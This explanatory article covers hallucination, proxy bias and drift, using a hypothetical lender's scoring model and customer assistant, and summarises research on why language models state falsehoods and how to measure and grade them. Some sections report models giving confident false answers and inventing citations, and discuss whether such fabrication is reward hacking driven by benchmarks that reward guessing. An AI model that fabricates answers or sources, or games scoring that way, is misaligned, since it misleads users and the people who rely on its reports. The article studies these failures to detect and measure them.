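# Hallucination, proxy bias and silent drift in AI systems: causes, detection and monitoring

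## What hallucination, proxy bias and drift are, and how they differ

Hallucination, proxy bias and drift are three ways an AI system can fail while appearing to run normally, without a crash or an error message. A chatbot hallucinates when it states a falsehood as though it were true. A model shows proxy bias when it treats groups of people unequally by using information that stands in for their race, sex or age. Drift is a change after release in the cases that reach the model, in how those cases turn out, or in the model itself. People tend to find these failures only by looking for them, and a search suited to one will usually miss the other two.

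### How a model learns, and where its errors come from

In machine learning, a developer collects examples, called training data, instead of writing rules as in a conventional program. Each example typically pairs an input with a label, the true outcome for that case. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. After release, the model processes new cases, and its outputs are reliable only as far as the patterns in the examples still hold.

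A hypothetical lender has records of 50,000 past loans. The inputs are what the borrower wrote on the application, such as income, debts, years in the current job and postcode. The label is whether the borrower repaid. The lender has trained a scoring model on these records to estimate the probability that a new applicant will default. It turns this probability into a decision by setting a threshold of 10 per cent, refusing anyone whose estimated risk is above that and approving the rest.

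The lender can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an applicant whom the model marks as too risky but who would have repaid. A missed case is an applicant whom the lender approves and who then defaults. If the lender lowers the threshold to 5 per cent, it will miss fewer defaulters but turn away more people who would have repaid. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. The same terms apply to tools that monitor models. A monitor raises a false alarm when it alerts staff although nothing is wrong, and it misses a case when it fails to alert them to a real failure.

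In statistics, a distribution is how often each kind of case occurs. The 50,000 old loans have a distribution of incomes, ages and loan sizes, and so do this month's applications, but the two may not match. The lender will also be slow to learn how well the model is doing, because it learns the label for a new loan only after months or years and never learns it for a refused applicant. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of model monitoring, lists such delayed and partial feedback among the field's common difficulties.

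The lender's second system is an assistant that answers customers' questions about fees, due dates and policies. It uses a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Here the lender uses a hosted model instead of building its own. A hosted model is one that a provider runs, can change and makes available over the internet.

### The three failures compared

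Suppose a customer asks the assistant whether early repayment carries a fee. The contract sets a charge of 2 per cent, but the assistant replies that early repayment is free. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as true without signalling doubt. If the assistant had said it did not know, the reply would have been an abstention, which may be unhelpful but gives the customer a reason to check elsewhere.

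*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a similar case at Air Canada, where the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Nothing in the system checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's actual policies before the passenger read them.

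Proxy bias concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The lender has removed race from its scoring model's inputs but kept the postcode. Where people of different races live in different districts, a postcode carries information about race, which makes it a proxy variable. If the model scores certain districts as risky, the lender will then refuse more applicants of one race, even though nobody there intended it.

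Drift can start outside the lender or inside its software. A new advertising campaign may bring in younger applicants than the model has seen (covariate shift), or a rise in living costs may make borrowers on a given income default more often (concept drift). The provider of the assistant's hosted model may also replace that model with a newer version that answers the same questions differently.

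| Failure | What goes wrong | Present on the first day? | Smallest evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model states a falsehood without signalling doubt | Yes, although a particular falsehood appears only when someone asks the right question | One answer and one reliable fact |
| Proxy bias | The model treats groups unequally through inputs that stand in for a protected attribute | Usually, because the model picks it up from its training data | Results for two groups, with enough people in each |
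| Drift | Inputs, their relation to outcomes, or the model itself change after release | No | The same measurement at two different times |

The last column matters most to anyone who has to run the checks. A clerk with the contract in hand can tell from a single reply that the assistant got the fee wrong. Proxy bias can't be established from a single loan refusal, because the applicant may have been refused for heavy debts. Resubmitting the application with a different postcode would show only whether the model uses postcodes. To learn whether postcodes are acting as a proxy for race, the lender has to compare approval rates across large groups of applicants. With only ten applicants in each group, chance could easily explain a gap between eight approvals and six.

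Detecting drift requires comparing data over time, so the lender should keep reference data, a sample from a period it trusts, to compare with the current month. A difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean the model is failing. December's applicants differ from June's every year, and the model may handle both well. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of monitoring practice, calls the task of telling real failures from harmless changes inherently ambiguous, partly because teams often lack timely labels.

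### Why ordinary software monitoring misses them

Companies have monitored their software for decades, and the lender surely has a dashboard. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, lists what such dashboards usually track: response time, availability, request volume, computing resource use, and error rates. An "error" here is a request that failed, as when a server returns nothing, so a wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success.

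The lender's scoring model should return a number between 0 and 1 within a fraction of a second. A biased score and a score from a stale model are also numbers between 0 and 1. Similarly, the false sentence "early repayment is free" arrives as fast, and in the same valid format, as a sentence that gives the correct fee. According to Naveed and colleagues, the problem arises because a learned system's behaviour depends on the model's learned numbers and on changing data, as well as on code and machines, and the numbers or the data can go wrong while the code runs exactly as written.

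*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report based on three workshops and 87 papers, makes the same distinction in different terms. It separates operational monitoring, which checks whether the service is consistent, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Among the main obstacles to functionality monitoring, it lists the shortage of reliable true answers and the difficulty of detecting drift.

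Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures for which a workable check exists but nobody has installed it. The false answer about the fee is of the second, easier kind, because the lender has the contract on file and can check the answer against it. Proxy bias may be harder to detect. If the lender has no record of its applicants' race, it will have to obtain or estimate that information before another dashboard alert can help. The lender also cannot safely assume that a commercial tool will work. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation of it, and only nine report testing it in live production.

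### How one accuracy figure can conceal all three

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is a better measure than response time, but it is still an average, so very different systems can have the same accuracy. For example, both of the lender's systems could score 90 per cent.

For the assistant, this means 900 correct replies to 1,000 test questions. The other 100 could all be abstentions or all be confident falsehoods about fees. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, but customers would fare much worse with the falsehoods.

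Suppose the lender runs the scoring model on 1,000 past borrowers and already knows which of them repaid. The borrowers belong to two groups, and four in five people in each group repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 800 | 200 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 640 | 160 |
| False alarms (the model would refuse, but they repaid) | 10 | 18 |
| Missed cases (the model would approve, but they defaulted) | 70 | 2 |
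| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Selection rate (share whom the model would approve) | 87.5% | 72% |

Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed case as one error each. But most errors in group A are loans to people who will not repay them, while most in group B are refusals of people who would. Among borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused about 11 per cent in group B and under 2 per cent in group A. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* warns that failures often occur in a subset of cases and do not show up in overall measures. In this example, even a separate accuracy figure for each group would look fine, and the gap shows only in the selection rates and in the two kinds of error counted separately. These figures do not identify the cause, so to call it proxy bias, the lender would still have to find the inputs that produce the gap.

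An average can also hide a change over time. If the scoring model is right 90 per cent of the time for eleven months and 78 per cent in the twelfth, its accuracy for the year is 89 per cent, assuming equal numbers of cases each month. And because labels arrive late, the most recent figure the lender can compute describes loans it made long ago.

### Which systems are exposed

Hallucination mainly concerns generative models, which produce text, images or other content. The scoring model produces estimates rather than statements, and one bad outcome cannot refute an estimate, because one in twenty applicants with a true risk of 5 per cent will default. Proxy bias and drift, by contrast, can affect any model that learns from data. Naveed and colleagues divide the concerns in much the same way, listing drift and fairness for traditional models and adding correctness and faithfulness to sources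 for generative ones.

The lender's assistant can therefore fail in all three ways. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, gives the example of a language model that performs less well in languages other than English or in certain dialects. A customer's way of writing could serve as a proxy variable for ethnic origin, and some customers would get worse answers. One failure can also cause another. If the lender changes its fee and nobody updates the assistant, a previously correct answer becomes false.

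### Official categories and a disputed word

The same NIST profile is the closest thing to an official American list of these risks. It lists twelve that generative AI creates or makes worse, including privacy breaches, weaker information security and easier access to knowledge about weapons. It calls hallucination "confabulation", defined as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". The category also includes outputs that contradict the user's prompt or the model's own earlier statements. A separate entry, "harmful bias or homogenization", covers amplified social biases, unequal performance between groups and overly uniform outputs. NIST also cautions that harms are relative to a baseline and that people can reasonably disagree about which baseline to use, which applies to any comparison of groups.

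Drift is not among the generative AI profile's twelve headings. It appears in the parent framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023 for all kinds of AI. An appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software gives "data, model, or concept drift" as a reason why AI systems may need more frequent maintenance, and also lists harmful bias. An organisation that works through only the profile's twelve headings could therefore overlook drift. The documents may change. In June 2026, the framework's official page stated that a revision was under way and still listed the generative AI profile of July 2024.

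NIST notes the objection that the word "hallucination" attributes a human experience to a machine. Researchers also disagree about what the word means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. The others used it more loosely, and some methods count an honest "I don't know" as a hallucination. Of 24 lead authors who answered a survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite found that about 40 per cent of researchers preferred the term "fabrication".

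Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" for any confident error. They use "confabulation" more narrowly than NIST does, for a hallucination that no rewording of the question corrects, and call one that some rewording does correct a "semantic illusion". The narrower usage is more practical because it separates errors that a lender might fix by changing its instructions to the assistant from errors that probably require giving the assistant information it lacks. Because definitions vary, comparing published hallucination rates requires checking what each study counted.

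## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

A language model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data was true. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and avoids harmful output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both stages. Pretraining produces errors because some facts follow no pattern, and post-training leaves many of them in place because most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. The first claim rests on a mathematical proof, while the second is an argument about incentives with less direct evidence.

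### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that wrote only valid statements would have to tell them apart from invalid ones. A model that judges badly should therefore also make mistakes when it writes.

Kalai and colleagues divide all the plausible statements on a subject, such as people's birthdays, into valid and false ones, counting "I don't know" as valid. They set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training data and half are false statements picked at random. A base model can classify these items without further training because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The misclassification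 rate is the share of items this rule gets wrong.

The theorem sets a lower limit on the error rate, which is the share of a base model's output that is false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is, a term explained below.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/E. But the statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, because half the test is divided equally among all the false statements. So each accepted falsehood adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

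The rule can also go wrong by rejecting true statements. Suppose the rejected true statements make up 10 per cent of the training data, and so 5 per cent of the test. A well-calibrated model will also devote about 10 per cent of its output to statements with probabilities low enough for the rule to reject. Most of that 10 per cent must be false, because V valid statements with a probability of at most 1/E each can make up at most V/E of the model's total output.

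A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the ratio term is about half a per cent. If a well-calibrated model misjudged 10 per cent of the test items, more than 19 per cent of its answers about birthdays would be false.

### Why a base model does not simply abstain

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak version of this. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the training text that does.

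Pretraining tends to make δ small. It penalises the model for giving low probability to text that people wrote. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training should make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues point to published results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

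A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly, in which people mostly state birthdays rather than admit they don't know them. The theorem's limit does not rule out such a model, because its δ is large. The reasoning applies to any system that developers fit closely to a body of text, whatever its design and whether or not it predicts one word at a time.

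### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help predict the next. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific limit from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The derivation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, roughly 20 per cent of future sightings will be of species not seen in those 100.

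Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20 per cent of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appears in the data, provided that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. The model has no information about these birthdays, and a random date is wrong 364 times in 365, so it will answer about 20 per cent of the questions with a false date. The share of statements about people who appear once is used here only to estimate how often questions will concern people who are missing. The model may still answer correctly about those who appear once, since it can memorise a single mention.

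The exact theorem subtracts the ratio term, δ and an allowance for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the allowance is half a percentage point and the guaranteed minimum error rate for a calibrated model is about 19 per cent. With a million examples, the allowance is almost 12 points, so the minimum falls to about 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method can keep errors to about the singleton rate, so for large datasets the theorem's minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

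A single lender's early repayment charge, like a person's birthday, may appear only once in the training data or not at all, and general knowledge of banking is not enough to infer that the charge is 2 per cent rather than 1 or 3.

### Other sources of error

Language models make some errors even when there is a clear pattern to learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. This is partly because language models receive text in fragments (here D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly. A better model can solve this kind of problem, but no model can deduce a birthday it has never seen.

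Errors in the training data are another source of falsehoods. The theorem assumes clean data, so misconceptions and conspiracy theories that a model learns from its training text add to the errors the theorem accounts for. Post-training removes some of them. Models also make mistakes on questions unlike those in their training data. Kalai and colleagues cite "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and may lead some models to answer incorrectly. Finally, some problems, such as decrypting a securely encrypted message, are beyond any practical computation.

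These causes need different fixes. Giving the lender's assistant access to the contract may stop it from misstating the fee, but won't help much if it miscalculates the total interest on a loan. A calculator might help with that error.

### Why guessing pays after pretraining

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is the better policy however small p is. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it a higher average score than saying "I don't know".

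"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer that contained hallucinations. The paper proposes deducting points for wrong answers.

The announcement of the research, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

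| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The model o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers as the other model. The other model was more cautious but still not dependable, because it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

This comparison shows that scoring by accuracy can reward guessing, but not that the tests made o4-mini guess. OpenAI says that evaluations contribute to hallucinations only indirectly, through developers who build models to score well. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training reduces some kinds of falsehood. To find out whether it increases others, researchers have to compare the same model before and after post-training.

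### An experiment with fake citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examines whether invented citations are a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. To anyone who doesn't check the references, an answer with invented ones looks as well supported as an answer with real ones, so training that rewards the appearance of support could encourage invention. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as an expected one.

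The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each subject, 100 questions concerned well-known sources, 100 concerned real but rarely cited ones, and 100 concerned things that did not exist, so any source given in reply had to be false. Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. They came from three families of openly available models, each with a base model and three stages of post-training. Every checkpoint answered every question under four instructions, producing 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation, and an answer without citations counted as honest.

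On the questions about obscure sources, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after the final stage of training. Most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, when developers train a model on example answers, before any training on preferences between answers. But the base models' share was low partly because they rarely cite anything. Only 5 per cent of answers from one base model contained a citation, compared with 76 per cent from its finished version.

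A second comparison changes only the instructions, which avoids some of this difficulty. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers across all three kinds of question.

| | Plain question | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28 percentage points less often with this instruction than when asked for citations, so length alone does not explain the result. When the instructions said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 32 per cent of answers contained a citation, compared with 68 per cent for the plain question.

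Post-training increased fabrication no more for obscure sources than for well-known ones, to within the precision of the study. One of Naboulsi's main predictions had been that the increase would be largest for obscure sources, where a real reference exists but the model is unlikely to have memorised it. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three checkpoints raised this to 83 per cent, and the estimate was then slightly in the opposite direction. The larger set also reduced the 47.8-point difference to 41.5 points. It included a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, that fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall among base models is not a general rule.

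Instruction-following alone could explain the main result, without reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that supplies sources without being able to look them up will invent some. Answers with more citations are also more likely to count as fabricated, because one fake is enough. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect was much weaker but did not disappear. In a separate test, a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations scored post-trained answers higher in 86 per cent of pairs. This tendency nearly vanished when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward for citing more would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but nobody has shown that such a reward produced them. Showing this would require changing the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

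The percentages are rough. The study relied partly on an AI judge whose strictness changed during the work, and the whole procedure caught 78 per cent of the fabricated citations in a blind check by hand. The 47.8-point difference was 33.5 points before a correction to the judging. The direction of the effect was the same in all three subjects.

### Evidence from inside models

Language models sometimes invent answers even though research suggests that they can internally distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns of internal activity, called features, in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named person, film, city or song. Strengthening the "known" features led a model to invent facts about unfamiliar names, while strengthening the "unknown" features led it to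 refuse questions about familiar ones.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to refuse is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user wants. The model then produces a plausible answer instead of refusing.

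Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied when ten models answer and when they abstain. They used questions with no definite answer, reading passages that lacked the answer, puzzles with a necessary document removed, and answerable questions for comparison. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin a reply such as "I don't know". In about 98 per cent of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

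This internal balance usually separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, often by a wide margin. But it still tipped towards answering for an average of 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11 to 41 per cent across models. The researchers traced the decision to a small set of components, typically about 5 per cent of those in the model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and others in later layers pushed towards abstaining, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the later components, even to a thousand times their normal strength, left false answers about as common.

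Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination of this kind is a failure of control, not of knowledge. That fits the argument about grading, since pressure to answer might lead a model to override its own signs of ignorance. But they did not test which part of training created the imbalance, and their main experiments used fairly small open models. A signal that a question has no answer also may not help when the question does have one, such as what the lender's fee is, and the model has learned the wrong figure.

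### Whether hallucination is inevitable

If models contain usable signals of what they don't know, better training might teach them to abstain at the right times. Kalai and colleagues disagree with several papers that claim to prove hallucination can never be eliminated, although some readers have taken their theorem as support for that claim. The theorem covers base models that remain calibrated, and post-training can change their calibration. They describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

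Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the best-known argument on the other side in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They number all the models in some large class and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once, and a variant makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) use the same technique, known as diagonalisation.

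The proof is sound, but it constructs a set of correct answers specifically to differ from the models' answers. It shows that no model can match every conceivable set of correct answers, which does not mean that a given model must be wrong about birthdays or bank charges. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their central theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as an assistant that can consult the lender's contract.

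Being wrong on infinitely many questions may also matter less than it seems. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but customers would not notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, even if the model still fails on infinitely many questions. This result is also theoretical and does not show that any developer will have enough data. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the training distribution perfectly would take a prohibitive amount.

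More recent theoretical work examines how much error or silence is unavoidable. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that must produce valid strings from an unknown language. It proves that some collections of languages require a higher hallucination rate than others, and that some cannot be generated whatever hallucination rate is allowed.

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) finds that allowing a system to abstain shifts the limit to coverage, the range of questions it can answer. For a formal theory rich enough to express ordinary arithmetic, no program can say "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that never errs must therefore leave unanswered some statements that the theory proves or disproves. This limit doesn't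 apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Nor does it apply to a finite list of questions, such as those about a lender's fees, because a program can store every correct answer.

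## Measuring how often a model hallucinates before it is used

The lender can store correct answers to the questions it foresees, but customers will ask others. Staff can estimate how often the assistant will answer falsely by asking it a sample of questions whose answers they know and counting the false replies. The resulting rate depends on which questions they choose, how they grade the replies and what they divide by.

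### Building the test

Staff first have to decide what counts as false. For the lender, the standard could be the contracts and fee schedule in force on the day of the test. Staff also need a rule for replies that are partly right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, uses four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8 and the model replies "25", the reply is graded partially correct, because it is accurate but less exact than the question required. For longer replies, staff must also choose whether to grade whole replies or single claims. If every reply contains ten claims and one of them is false, the hallucination rate is 10 per cent by claim and 100 per cent by reply.

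The questions should come from the intended use, such as past customer emails, in roughly the proportions customers ask them. Each should have only one right answer. Several cases fitted a question about which case dealt with a point of contract law, so Jackson and colleagues reworded it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The lender would similarly have to name the loan product and contract date in its questions.

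To test the assistant's caution, the lender should include some questions that have no answer, such as the fee on a type of loan that the lender has never offered, and others about real loans that it rarely sells. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more readily when the item was invented, so a test that uses only invented loans could make the assistant look more cautious than it is.

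The test instructions should tell the model that it may abstain. In other respects, the test should match the finished product, including the model's version, its access to documents and its reasoning effort (a setting for how much working the model does before it answers). A result for one setting may not hold for another. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 46 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, 29 per cent at low effort, 34 per cent at medium and 26 per cent at high.

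Suppose the lender puts 300 questions to its assistant, with these results:

| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 questions with an answer | 204 (85%) | 12 (5%) | 24 (10%) |
| 60 questions without an answer | – | 9 (15%) | 51 (85%) |

Overall, 7 per cent of the replies are false, but that figure depends on the lender's decision to make a fifth of the questions unanswerable. If only 5 per cent of customers' real questions have no answer, the expected share of false replies is 5.5 per cent. Reporting the shares of correct, false and abstained replies for each kind of question lets readers redo this calculation for their own mix of questions.

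### Scoring with a confidence threshold

To choose between two assistants, the lender may want to combine these shares into one score. Scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing, so Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing false answers and suggest stating the penalty in the test's instructions. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a false answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

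A model that answers with probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a false answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right therefore gains an average of 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60 per cent likely to be right loses an average of 0.6 points and would do better to abstain.

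The threshold should reflect the harm a false answer does. If the lender thinks that misstating a fee does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. The lender might accept a lower threshold for questions about branch opening hours.

### Checking the grader

Staff can grade 300 replies by hand, but larger tests usually rely on a second language model to grade the first one's replies. That grader also makes mistakes, so staff should label a sample of replies without seeing its grades, then compare their labels with those grades.

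Overall agreement with the staff is a poor measure of a grader when false replies are rare. If 7 per cent of replies are false, a grader that approves everything agrees with the staff 93 per cent of the time. The lender also needs to know what share of false replies the grader catches and what share of acceptable replies it wrongly marks as false.

Suppose the grader marks 80 per cent of false replies as false, but also 2 per cent of acceptable ones. If 7 per cent of replies are really false, it will mark about 7.5 per cent, which is close. If only 1 per cent are false, it will mark 2.8 per cent, and most of those will be acceptable. Staff can correct the measured rate by subtracting 2 per cent and dividing the result by 0.78, the difference between the grader's two rates. To estimate those two rates well, they should label many of the replies the grader marked as false and a random sample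 of those it approved, then weight the two samples by how common each kind of reply is.

Jackson and colleagues compared four models' grades with human grades and used the model that agreed best, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, now grades with a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A lender that replaced its grader would have to compare the new model's grades with its staff's labels again.

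Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten replies about scientific research. Their automatic grader matched the pair's agreed labels on 97 per cent of claims for whether the cited work was real and correctly described, and on 88 per cent for whether the work supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other about 93 per cent of the time on both questions, so some of the grader's mismatches probably reflect hard cases. Ten replies in one subject are a small basis for trusting the grader in law or medicine.

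### The same result as 12 or 57 per cent

AA-Omniscience shows how much the denominator matters. In this closed-book test, models answer from memory, without search or documents. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 short questions on 42 topics. The original version instructed models to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect answers, out of all questions. A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

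In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first at maximum effort, with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts false answers from correct ones, so the model answered about 12 per cent of all questions falsely. The published "hallucination rate" divides the false answers only by the questions that the model got wrong, got partly right or declined to answer. These make up 21 per cent of the test for Claude Fable 5.2, so its hallucination rate is 12 divided by 21, or about 57 per cent.

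Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who asked the model questions like these would get a false answer about 12 per cent of the time. The 57 per cent is the share of false answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it reflects how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. This rate can rise even as a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9 per cent of questions that it now skips or only partly answers, it would give no more false answers than before, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100 per cent.

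Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, 4 per cent at medium effort. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, places it among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. The rate applies to the remaining questions, at most 55 per cent, so the model gives false answers to no more than about 2 per cent of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58 per cent accuracy and an 11 per cent hallucination rate for the same model at high effort. The model gave more false answers at high effort, but how many more correct answers it gave depends on its accuracy at medium effort.

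The table shows how Claude Fable 5.2 and two Google models score under three penalties. The false shares and scores are calculated from rounded figures, so small differences mean little.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 58% | 48% |
| False, as a share of all questions | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Published or implied "hallucination rate" | 57% | 11% | 4% |
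| Score if a false answer costs 1 point (t = 0.5) | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if it costs 3 points (t = 0.75) | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| Score if it costs 9 points (t = 0.9) | −29 | 17 | 29 |

The most knowledgeable model scores highest when the penalty for errors is low, but the most cautious model overtakes it as the penalty rises. At a threshold of 0.75, all three models score nearly the same. The instructions did not mention the higher penalties, and the models might have abstained more often if they had been included.

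These scores are far above those of a year earlier. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a best net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a system that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Version 1.1 is not directly comparable with the earlier version, but easier questions do not explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

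### How many questions are enough

If the assistant gives no false answers to 300 questions, its true rate of false answers could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 replies with no false answers is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. After n trials with no failures, the upper limit on the rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, the lender would need about 3,000 questions without a false answer.

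If customers asked 100,000 questions a month, a rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false answers a month. The rule also holds only if the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask. Asking the assistant one question ten times is not equivalent to asking it ten different questions.

Smaller subsets have wider margins of error. In the lender's results above, 12 false replies to 240 answerable questions are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 9 per cent. For the 60 unanswerable questions, the range is about 7 to 27 per cent.

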